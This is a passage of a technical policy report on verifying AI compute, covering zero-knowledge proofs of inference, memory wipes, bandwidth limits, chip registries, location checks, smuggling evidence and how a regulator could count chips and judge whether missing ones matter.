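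The proposed method is supposed to work even against training algorithms designed to defeat it. This claim rests on an argument about what any training algorithm would need, and a cleverer algorithm could weaken it, though it would have to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. The method is useful only at sites whose operators declare no training. It also lets through the generation of private training data, which is inference but counts toward training compute under the Commission's guidelines. A regulator would have to find out separately where the generated text went.

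### Proofs that replace the re-run

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private data used in it. The verifier would then need neither the operator's secrets nor a trusted computer to re-run the computation on.

Checking a computation can take less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's running time goes to multiplying large tables of numbers. To check that a table C is the product of A and B, a checker can choose a random column of numbers r, calculate A(Br), and compare the result with Cr. If C is wrong, the two will almost certainly differ. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes 10¹² individual multiplications and the check takes 3 × 10⁸. Real proof systems combine many checks of this general kind and mask the numbers with random values so that the proof doesn't reveal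 them.

Anthropic published the most advanced public example, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. Anthropic researchers built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. With FlashProve, a provider publishes a commitment to a model's weights and then attaches a proof to each answer. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the answer can check the proof on an ordinary processor.

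The team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for each token. One H100 proved about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was 18.78 megabytes, and checking it took 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. Preparing the model took 39 minutes and has to be repeated after about 16 million requests. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) gives the main overhead as 70 to 95 times the GPU time that vLLM, a standard program for running language models, needs to process the same text.

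FlashProve is still much faster than VerInf, an earlier system. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's report, while FlashProve's rate implies about nine seconds. That figure is an average over a steady stream of work, and a single proof may take much longer. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method, cites 58.8 seconds for FlashProve to prove one new token after a 1,024-token prompt.

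FlashProve's restrictions matter more to a regulator than its speed. Infobae reports that it handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain, and works only with mixture-of-experts models. It hides the weights but not the architecture. It also proves the output of a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always picks words by a fixed rule, whereas commercial services calculate with rounded decimals and usually choose words partly at random. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that the researchers compared 192 answers from ordinary inference with the whole-number version, and none matched its top choice at every word. An honest company serving customers in the usual way would therefore fail a strict check.

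Song tries to fix this by proving a random sample of the calculations the chips actually performed, with an allowance for rounding. In tests on five models, the method rejected none of several million honest calculations. But with the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass, and stricter settings require more computation. The largest complete demonstrations also used models far smaller than Maverick. Song also points out that proofs of this kind show that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not which chip performed it. A regulator could confirm that an answer came from an approved model and still not know what the other chips in the building were doing. To learn that, it also needs the tap, so that it can demand an explanation for everything that leaves the building.

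Proofs of training are at an earlier stage. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose a system that would replace self-reporting, and aim to keep the resulting slowdown in training below 10 percent. That target is ambitious given FlashProve's overhead.

### Does sampling make the proofs affordable?

Some argue that monitoring a data center with zero-knowledge proofs does not require proving every answer. The operator can commit to all its traffic and produce proofs only for the few records that the verifier selects later. Researchers usually dismiss the proofs as too expensive for this purpose, and an operator that proved every answer with FlashProve would need dozens of times as many chips as it uses now.

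Some arithmetic helps to judge the reply. Suppose that the operator reserves 0.1 percent of its computing for proofs, that proving costs 80 times as much as ordinary processing, and that an average conversation contains 10,000 tokens. A word in the answer depends on everything before it, so the proof has to cover the whole conversation. One check then costs as much as processing 800,000 tokens, and the operator can afford one for every 800 million tokens that it handles. At a million tokens a second, it would complete 299 checks in just under three days. So the regulator could have a 95 percent chance of catching violations in 1 percent of the traffic twice a week, at a thousandth of the cost of running the site. At VerInf's speed, the same 299 checks would take over 40 years on the same budget. (The comparison assumes similar hardware.)

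When proofs took a million times as much computation as the original work, the main objection to sampling was that it required proving whole conversations. A proposed shortcut would have the operator hash the model's stored intermediate results and prove only the last step. This takes less computation but lets much larger violations through, because each step produces perhaps 30 kilobytes of new intermediate results to account for, while a token takes up about 2 bytes. If the verifier checks one step in a billion, about 30 terabytes could pass before it should expect to examine a false step, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model many times over.

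Given FlashProve's costs, the case for sampling is persuasive even without the shortcut, at least for inference. But the prototype can't yet handle a 10,000-token conversation or prove the arithmetic that companies actually use, and the software might accept a false proof. Programmers of earlier proof systems sometimes left out a necessary condition, and nobody noticed until later. Anthropic's team wrote formal proofs for its protocol and a slow checking program, but Help Net Security notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the formal version and the running code all agree.

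A regulator willing to accept weaker guarantees can use faster proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the operator commits to every intermediate value in a computation, then reveals a few randomly chosen paths through the model. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, while an older zero-knowledge system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove inference on the small model Llama 2 7B. The faster proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes against 183 kilobytes, and it reveals the weights along the chosen paths.

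### Limiting bandwidth and wiping memory

A verifier can also make training impractical at a site that declares only inference. Training needs far more traffic between chips than serving customers does, so the operator could remove the backend network between racks and limit each rack's remaining connection to, say, 10 megabytes a second. By rough estimates, this limit leaves enough capacity for ordinary text services, though perhaps not for video. At that speed, a terabyte-sized update for a trillion-parameter model would take 28 hours to leave one rack, whereas normal training sends an update every few seconds.

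Training methods that exchange much less data weaken this limit. One such method successfully trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. If the method's data savings carried over to a trillion-parameter model, a limit of 10 megabytes a second would slow training about tenfold instead of stopping it. They may not carry over, because Covenant-72B is far smaller than frontier models and its training used only about 20 groups of chips.

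Wiping the chips' memory regularly would make such methods harder to use, because each rack would lose any training progress made since the last wipe. The operator would then reload only the approved model. The difficulty is proving that the memory is empty. In a procedure tested by the engineering firm Amodo Design, the verifier sends a starting number, from which the machine calculates enough data to fill its entire memory. The verifier then requests the contents of random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer, which is too short to recalculate them. A machine that answers correctly must have stored the data, leaving almost no room for anything else. All the memory has to be filled at once, because otherwise the operator could preserve the old contents by moving them from one part to another.

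Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports that disks were the bottleneck in wiping memory. Filling a 1-terabyte drive took about 1 hour 35 minutes because its write speed fell sharply after the first 12 gigabytes. The often-quoted figure of 24 hours is a projection from this drive to a system with Nvidia's newer GB200 chips and 15 terabytes of disks. Writing to several disks at once might shorten that time. Based on tests with H200s, the firm projects 43 minutes for one tray of GB200 chips without disks. The firm also corrected its first published results, which had omitted part of a security requirement.

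A daily 43-minute wipe would take up 3 percent of the chips' time, which an operator might accept if its disks were outside the racks. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that wipes every few minutes could delay training by at least a year if governments introduced them early enough. A single wipe currently takes many times longer than that interval.

### How ready the methods are

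| Method | State in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the operator's own logs | Usable now with ordinary software | Assurance that the logs are complete |
| Taps that hash all outside traffic | Detailed design; Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to take a small team a few months | A working device that has survived attempts to defeat it |
| Exact replay of inference | Shown on four types of Nvidia chip | A trial on a busy commercial service |
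| Replay of training | Research proposals and early methods | Affordable checkpoints and tests at frontier scale |
| Limits on the size of each task | Published protocols and a theoretical argument | A trial in a working data center |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Working prototype for 1,024 tokens | Long conversations and ordinary arithmetic |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Proposal | A working system at frontier scale |
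| Bandwidth limits | Possible with existing equipment | Evidence of how much they slow frontier training |
| Memory wiping | Tests on small systems | Fast wiping of disks and whole racks |

UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to put FlashProve into service. The complete monitoring system that Cankaya hopes to fit to existing data centers exists only as a working draft. The targets are to install it within weeks or months, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the hardware and ideally less than 1 percent.

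A regulator can use the method in the first row of the table before the others are ready. It could require developers to send a hash of their job logs every day and to keep the logs for several years. The hashes would prevent a developer from rewriting an entry after an auditor started asking questions, but they wouldn't reveal a job that the developer never logged. The regulator could also test the saved logs by replay once the tools are good enough.

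## Looking for chips and data centers outside the monitored set

A regulator with a power meter, a network tap and a hashed log at every declared data center would still know nothing about an undeclared one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, by Cankaya and colleagues, describes the network tap and puts undeclared computing "fully outside of the scope" of its design. After the regulator switches from checking past declarations to continuous monitoring, it therefore still has to ask whether all the chips running today have been declared.

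Finding unmonitored clusters that are running now is in one way easier than finding those that ran in 2024, because a working cluster draws power, gives off heat and needs staff and spare parts. But the results soon go out of date, because factories ship more chips every day.

### Following chips instead of searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to trying to detect secret data centers, though they would do some of both. Few companies make the chips, so the supply chain is easier to watch, and secret data centers may be hard to find. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, which splits the training of one model across several data centers.

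A search for large buildings alone would miss chips spread across many small sites. Suppose, for illustration, that an H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts once servers and cooling are included, twice the chip's rated maximum. A single site with 100,000 H100s would then draw 140 megawatts, while 20 sites with 5,000 each would draw only 7 megawatts apiece. At 40 percent of peak speed, one small site would take 58 days to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. All 20 together would take about three days if splitting the work didn't slow them down, or six if it halved their speed.

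Distributed training is less of a problem for a chip registry, because the number of missing chips is the same whether they are at one site or many. But it still makes chip tracking harder. A regulator would like to exempt sites with few chips, but Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, so even fairly small sites may need monitoring. The regulator also can't ignore small losses from many owners, since one buyer may be collecting the chips for such a run.

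### Counting chips from the factory to the buyer

A registry would give each advanced chip an identity at the factory and record every owner until somebody destroys it. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips. If 1.5 percent of the registered chips had disappeared, 199 checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The regulator would then know that chips were missing, but not where they had gone or whether they were together.

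The records become less reliable after the first sale. Chips pass from designers and server builders through a few big distributors to many small resellers around the world (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). An auditor can compare export licences, shipping documents and warehouse receipts for a sample of chips, but following every resale would require records from companies in many countries. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore limit these checks mainly to direct sales by US companies and their subsidiaries. Documents can also be forged, and they expect the method to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

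Chip buyers can hide their identity even when they buy directly from the manufacturer. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced chips. If the allegation is true, an accurate count of TSMC's output would not have revealed who owned the chips.

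A registry's usefulness also depends on which chips it covers. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* notes that some people have converted gaming cards to run AI workloads. Those cards would be missing from a list of data center accelerators.

### How many chips might be missing

AI 2040, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, gives the most ambitious figure for coverage, estimating that its plan would account for at least 98.5 percent of the chips. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to control AI development together. The two governments would take joint control of new chips, trace existing ones through the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and move them to data centers that both sides can inspect. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, summarises the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

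That number is the planners' untested estimate of what would be possible if both governments cooperated. *How to Catch a GPU*, which worked from production and sales figures, left about 5 percent of chips unaccounted for, more than three times as many as the plan allows.

The plan assumes that the other 1.5 percent is hidden and that its owner uses it to train the most dangerous military AI possible. The planners calculate that the owner would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way. A regulator with a lower threshold for concern would be less reassured, because 1.5 percent of the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 could reach the EU threshold in about a day, although one country's hidden share would be smaller.

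Evidence from smuggling suggests that large numbers of chips do go astray, although the figures measure different things:

- **An estimate of the total.** Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. They would have made up 6 percent of the country's capacity for inference and 10 percent of its capacity for training. Higher estimates put the shares at 30 and 40 percent.
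- **Cases and transactions.** Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the nonprofit C4ADS identified $13.4 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips moving through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. Court cases involve far larger sums. A New York broker pleaded guilty in a case about the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026).
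- **A count of working chips.** The security firm Lava searched the internet for GPU monitoring software that operators had left open to the public. The Vanguard USA reports that it found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs at internet addresses located in China, including 374 from the restricted Blackwell generation. Lava cautions that the traffic may have passed through China from chips elsewhere, and that the finding doesn't prove any breach of export controls.

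Nvidia calls smuggling a "nonfactor" and told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases showed diversion of less than half a percent. Those cases include only detected smuggling. Even so, half a percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would be 100,000.

None of these figures measures how much computing is hidden from a regulator. A chip smuggled into another country may be in a well-known data center there, and a developer may leave a legally purchased cluster out of its declaration.

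### Asking a chip where it is

A server at a known place (a landmark) can check a chip's location remotely by sending the chip a message and timing the reply. The chip signs the reply with a secret key to prove its identity. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away. Even at the speed of light in empty space, the limit would be 750 kilometres. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Grunewald explaining that this lets officials rule out a chip being further away than it should be. Delaying the reply doesn't help a smuggler, because it only makes the chip look more distant.

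The method is imprecise because each extra millisecond a reply spends in network equipment adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. More landmarks, especially nearby ones, make it more precise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that several dozen would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide.

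Published accuracy figures vary widely:

| Source | Accuracy | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | About 32 km (20 miles) at best | Expert assessment reported in the press |
| Foundation for American Innovation | About 97 km (60 miles), median | Figure from supporters of a location-check law |
| *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* | 44 km for one chip, 270 km for another | Measurements of two chips |

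The first figure comes from Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), and the second from Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which describes it as precise enough to identify the country almost every time. That may be true in the middle of a large country, but a 32-kilometre radius around Singapore includes part of Malaysia. The measurements come from *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), which used 167 landmarks to place the less precisely located chip. These measurements are too few to show how well the method would work across a whole fleet.

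None of these figures is good enough to distinguish a declared data center from a secret one across town. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a location check can be very precise when the landmark is close, so a landmark inside each declared site could make this distinction. The paper also describes a more private version of the check, in which the chip proves only that it is in a permitted area.

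The check depends on the chip's key staying secret, because anyone who extracts the key can have another device answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

A registered chip that stops responding is a useful signal, but the chip may simply have broken. Erben and colleagues report failures every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips, so an inspector would not notice a few missing chips a day among the broken ones. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners at short notice to return randomly chosen chips. They rate such requests as highly effective, though nobody yet uses them for export controls. The regulator could extend these requests to chips that an owner reports as broken.

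### Location checks in December 2026

Nvidia introduced its tracking software, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional tool for managing data centers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that the software estimates a chip's location from network delays, about as accurately as looking up an internet address. Nvidia later made the software a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware.

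On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further and said it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and that Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse.

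Nvidia says the tool monitors more than 100,000 data center GPUs. In October the company said tens of millions of its GPUs were in service in approved countries. If that means at least 20 million, the tool covers only about 0.5% of them.

It also gives weaker evidence about older chips. NVIDIA says that the software supports its Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but that attestation (cryptographic proof that a chip is genuine and nobody has tampered with its configuration) is available only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Transformer reports that delay-based checks were successfully demonstrated on H100s, which are Hopper chips, so the lack of attestation may be due more to NVIDIA's software than to the hardware.

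Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the US Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill earlier in 2026, and on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to add it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act is likely to become law, but it had not done so as of early December.

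The Center for AI Safety, which supports the act, says the act doesn't prescribe a particular technology and would allow periodic on-site audits instead. Such audits would suit data centers with no internet connection. But because the act concerns exports, it would not help a US regulator find a hidden cluster of chips that never left the country.

### Customers who rent instead of buying

A location check can't show who is using a chip. A foreign developer can rent thousands of accelerators in a data center that is where it should be, so cloud companies need to identify their customers.

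In November 2026 the Commerce Department tried to close this gap for Chinese developers. According to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, its rule requires a licence to ship certain chips to overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. An operator may also need a licence before it starts serving such a customer with chips it already has. Martin adds that companies now need licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

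Identity checks work best before a sale. Avellar and Grunewald expect automated searches of company filings to uncover some concealed owners, but say these checks can't serve as ongoing monitoring. After the sale, an auditor could examine how much computing a cloud company provides to each customer. A sudden jump from 100 chips to 10,000 would be a reason to ask questions. A customer that used several cloud companies could still escape notice unless those companies compared their records.

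A published model can sometimes reveal undeclared computing. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* describes how a research group called UnemploymentLabs looked for traces of the chips used in training. Training starts with random parameters, and their pattern depends on how the chip divides up the work. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 processing units, while different Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. The researchers repeated the process on the same kinds of chips and matched the results to several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4. They could also roughly estimate how many chips each developer had used.

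The researchers stress that the result doesn't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, so it would not work on a secret model. But a regulator could compare the result with the developer's declared hardware, and a mismatch would be a good reason to look for an undeclared cluster or rental contract.

### Finding buildings from above and through their power supply

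Unlike a registry, a search for buildings can find chips whose history nobody knows. The largest sites are the easiest to find. Alexander describes data centers the size of small cities that use the output of entire power plants.

Satellite images can show construction, cooling equipment and new power lines months before a site opens. Thermal images can then show whether the site is giving off heat. Neither shows what is inside, so an analyst may confuse an AI data center with an ordinary one, a cryptocurrency mine or a factory. Small sites are even harder to identify because a developer could fit a 7-megawatt cluster into an existing building, and images might show little more than some additional cooling equipment.

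Shared data centers are hard to monitor by satellite even when they are large. Tom's Hardware reports that in April 2026 a Malaysian landlord ended its contract with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation over suspected chip diversion, and reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that is enough for about 49,000 H100s. The data center would look the same in satellite images before and after the change of tenant.

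Electricity records are another source of evidence about the same sites. A company that wants 140 megawatts usually has to ask the grid operator long before its chips arrive, so the regulator could learn of the plan in time to ask what the power is for. A request for 7 megawatts would attract much less attention because many factories need as much. Grid records can also miss a site that generates its own power, although the site would still need fuel and generating equipment.

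Supplier records can fill some of these gaps, because a buyer may order servers, network switches, transformers or cooling equipment before the building is finished. Used equipment and purchases through many resellers are harder to trace.

### Inspections and tips

Inspectors can find a cluster of any size if they know which building to enter. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but expensive, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. Inspectors need a list of the serial numbers that should be at the site and should test whether the machines work.

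In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the men showed inspectors dummy servers in place of machines that had already gone to China. Video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake, including with AI-generated images.

An accurate count can also be out of date the next day. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the GPUs there. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department nevertheless put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies on 23 November. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

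Tips and secret intelligence can lead inspectors to sites that every other search has missed, but regulators can't predict when they will arrive. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected from chip smugglers. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that officials would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible tip. An intelligence agency may know of a site earlier but be unwilling to reveal how. The regulator then needs a separate reason to inspect it.

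### Continuous searches and occasional sweeps

Avellar and Grunewald suggest running delay-based checks continuously as the first means of detection, confirming the results with occasional video inspections, and visiting sites for anomalies or high-risk exports. The table extends this idea to the other searches. The building sizes are rough judgements based on the arithmetic above, since no one has measured these detection limits.

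| Search | What it can find | How soon | What it misses | How to run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Individual chips, or patterns of small losses | At the next sale or delivery report | Chips sold before it began, and false buyers | Continuously, with random audits |
| Location checks | Individual registered chips | Minutes to days, depending on how often chips must answer | Chips that never report, and who is using them | Continuously |
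| Customer identification | Large customers of known cloud companies | Before the rental, or at the next audit | Front companies, and developers that own their chips | At sign-up, and when usage jumps |
| Satellite and thermal images | Sites of about 100 megawatts, and smaller ones if something else draws attention to them | Weeks to months | Shared, converted or well-hidden buildings | In sweeps, with repeat images of suspicious sites |
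| Electricity records | New users of tens of megawatts | Often before the site opens | Small sites, and those with their own power | Continuously for new connections, in sweeps for old ones |
| Supplier records | Large orders of specialised equipment | Weeks to months | Used equipment and split orders | In sweeps |
| Inspections | Clusters of any size at a known address | The day of the visit | Everything elsewhere | When another search raises suspicion, plus some at random |
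| Tips and intelligence | Sites of any size | Unpredictable | Secrets kept by a small, loyal group | Through a permanently open channel |

Searches can run continuously when they are mostly automated and each new event leaves a record. Periodic sweeps make more sense when people have to interpret images or visit sites. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls, has little capacity for more of this manual work. Avellar and Grunewald say that even the $450 million requested for its 2027 budget would not fully close its resource gap, so they propose that private companies and auditors do much of the checking.

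If a hidden cluster can finish a forbidden run in three days, a yearly sweep would probably come too late to stop the first run. But chips last for years, so finding them would still prevent later runs. If each sweep had a 30 percent chance of finding a particular hidden site, and all searches were independent, three yearly sweeps would have a 66 percent chance of finding it. Adding a different kind of search with the same odds each year would raise that to 88 percent.

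As with repeated checks of old declarations, those odds are too optimistic if every sweep misses the same kinds of sites. A regulator could study satellite images one year and equipment orders the next, and spend part of each year's budget searching regions where it has no reason to expect a data center.

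## Making the switch and setting rules for reopening the past

No regulator appears to have published a procedure for moving from checks of past compute declarations to continuous monitoring. The steps below borrow from a draft treaty, nuclear safeguards and tax auditing. They use the same invented example, in which a national regulator is about to start monitoring a large developer that has declared 97,000 accelerators. Each performs at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, like an H100.

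### Orders to keep records, and a period for corrections

Before it announces anything else, the regulator should order the developer to keep its records, including job logs, checkpoints, delivery notes and proof of scrapping. The order should also forbid the developer from selling, moving or destroying chips without notice. Some useful records may not exist yet. Avellar and Grunewald note that US export rules don't generally require inventory logs, although data centers with a special authorisation must keep them and report twice a year. The regulator may therefore have to require the developer to make a list of its chips.

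A developer might still delete files and blame routine housekeeping. To catch this, the regulator can collect a list of the files and their hashes on the first day, then ask for a random selection of those files a month later. If a listed file is missing, the developer has broken the order. The list can't reveal files that the developer deleted before the first day.

The next step is a correction period of, say, 60 days, in which a developer that reports an omission pays a reduced penalty instead of risking the full amount. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does something similar in its Compliance Assurance Process (CAP), in which it and a large company settle tax questions before the company files its return. Companies with several past years still under audit can first enter a preliminary phase. According to the law firm Miller Canfield, the company then tells the auditors about its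 material transactions in those years, and the audit concentrates on material items.

A developer has a financial reason to confess only if the reduced fine is lower than what it expects to lose by staying silent. If the full fine is €100 million and the developer thinks it has a 60 percent chance of being caught, silence costs it €60 million on average, so a reduced fine of €50 million makes confession worthwhile. If the omission is a hidden cluster with only a 20 percent chance of discovery, the reduced fine has to be below €20 million. A single discount for every omission will therefore lead developers to confess the errors that inspectors would probably have found anyway.

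A developer that admits to a hidden cluster may also fear losing the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would let owners keep their chips and continue using them for permitted work in monitored buildings. It also suggests that governments buy chips from owners who prefer to sell, or subsidise electricity for those who cooperate.

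The main danger of a correction period is that a developer uses it to find a better hiding place. Scher and colleagues would send staff to the biggest data centers on the first day to stop chips from leaving. Large companies make honest mistakes, so if no developer corrects anything, the discount is probably too small or nobody expects to be caught.

In the invented case, the developer reports 3,000 more chips that a subsidiary had been using for tests, which brings its declared total to 100,000.

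### Counting chips and sites

The regulator now compares the developer's chips with its suppliers' shipping records:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Shipped by suppliers | 102,000 |
| Present at declared sites | 100,000 |
| Documented as scrapped | 1,500 |
| Unexplained | 500 |

Software can read the serial numbers of all 100,000 chips, and inspectors can check a random sample by hand. If 790 of the listed chips were fake or absent, a sample of about 380 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Because stickers are easy to forge, Avellar and Grunewald suggest switching a chip on and confirming its identity cryptographically. For return requests, they would give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip, so that there is little time to bring it back from abroad.

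The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways of hiding missing nuclear material, and several would work for chips. An operator can borrow items from another site while inspectors visit, put dummies in place of missing items, or exaggerate how much it has discarded. To prevent borrowing, inspectors should count every site on the same days and freeze transfers during the count. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice and prior approval for any transfer. Signs of possible borrowing include the same serial number turning up at two sites, or the developer asking to move many chips just before a count.

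Inspectors should check scrapped chips as carefully as missing ones. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a fleet of 102,000 would lose about 460 chips a year, so 1,500 scrapped chips is more than three years' worth. If most of the invented developer's chips are only two years old, inspectors should ask why so many failed. The study covers one center, and more heavily used chips may wear out faster, so the high number doesn't prove the developer lied.

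Scher and colleagues propose a stricter rule that counts a broken chip as working until inspectors have certified its destruction. If the developer has certificates for only 900 of its 1,500 scrapped chips, this rule raises the unexplained total from 500 to 1,100.

The shipping total can also be wrong. If inspectors find chips on site that no supplier lists, the developer has been buying secondhand or through someone else, and the true total is higher than 102,000. The regulator then has to trace those purchases before it can trust the account.

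A regulator with many developers to count should start with the largest clusters. Scher and colleagues propose that monitoring cover clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters of between 16 and 100 would follow within two years. Because most chips are in relatively few buildings, this schedule covers most of the computing power quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it also gives owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them.

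The opening count of chips deserves more effort than any later one. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that if governments track every new chip into a monitored site, they need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins. In practice some new chips will escape tracking, so the search has to continue, but a thorough opening count leaves fewer hidden chips to find.

### Deciding whether 500 missing chips matter

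At 40 percent of peak speed, the number of chip-days (one chip working for one day) needed to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is

10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 289,000 chip-days

The 500 missing chips would therefore need about 579 days. To decide whether that is acceptable, the regulator needs a material quantity, which is the number of missing chips above which it treats the account as open. The IAEA bases its timeliness goals on similar estimates of how long it would take to make bomb parts, which range from 7–10 days for plutonium metal to 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium.

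Suppose the regulator decides that missing chips should not be able to reach the threshold within a year. The material quantity is then 289,000 chip-days ÷ 365 days, or about 790 chips. The gap of 500 chips is smaller than that, so the regulator can close the chip account for now. But if 600 of the scrapped chips lack certificates, the gap grows to 1,100, which exceeds the material quantity, and 1,100 chips could reach the threshold in about 263 days.

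The answer depends on the assumed speed of the chips and the size of training run that worries the regulator. Scher and colleagues assume that hidden chips would calculate in an 8-bit format at 50 percent of peak speed. At that speed, 500 H100s would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 234 days, and the material quantity would fall to about 320 chips, so the 500 would be material. But if the regulator worried only about runs of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that Erben and colleagues favour, the same 500 chips would need more than six years even at this faster speed.

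The regulator should choose the threshold, speed and time limit before the count. Otherwise the developer will argue for whatever assumptions make its gap immaterial. The regulator should also set the chip limit in H100-equivalents, since 500 newer chips, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s, could finish the run in 231 days.

### How often to recount

Recounting the other 100,000 chips can reveal new losses, but it won't find the 500 that are already gone. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which someone takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which someone takes small amounts that add up.

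Suppose tests show that the sensors at declared sites would promptly detect the removal of 1,000 chips, but might miss a smaller removal. In the worst case, someone removes just under 1,000 chips the day after a count, which raises the number missing from 500 to about 1,500. Those chips would need 193 days to reach the threshold.

They may need less time, because the missing chips could have been working since they disappeared. If the last reliable record of those 500 chips is from 200 days ago, they could already have done 100,000 chip-days of work. The 1,500 chips would then need only 126 more days. A recount every 90 days would leave 36 days to investigate, which is tight but possible. Scher and colleagues also chose 90 days between updates to their chip register, though for a treaty with much lower training limits.

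To catch a protracted diversion, the regulator must carry the gap forward from one count to the next. A developer that loses 200 chips every quarter stays below the material quantity each time, but its total losses, including the original 500, pass 790 at the second recount. If the regulator wrote off the gap after each count, it would never notice the diversion.

Suppose inspectors had found only 95,500 chips at the declared sites, leaving 5,000 unexplained. Those chips could reach the threshold in about 58 days. If they disappeared 200 days ago, they could have finished three runs.

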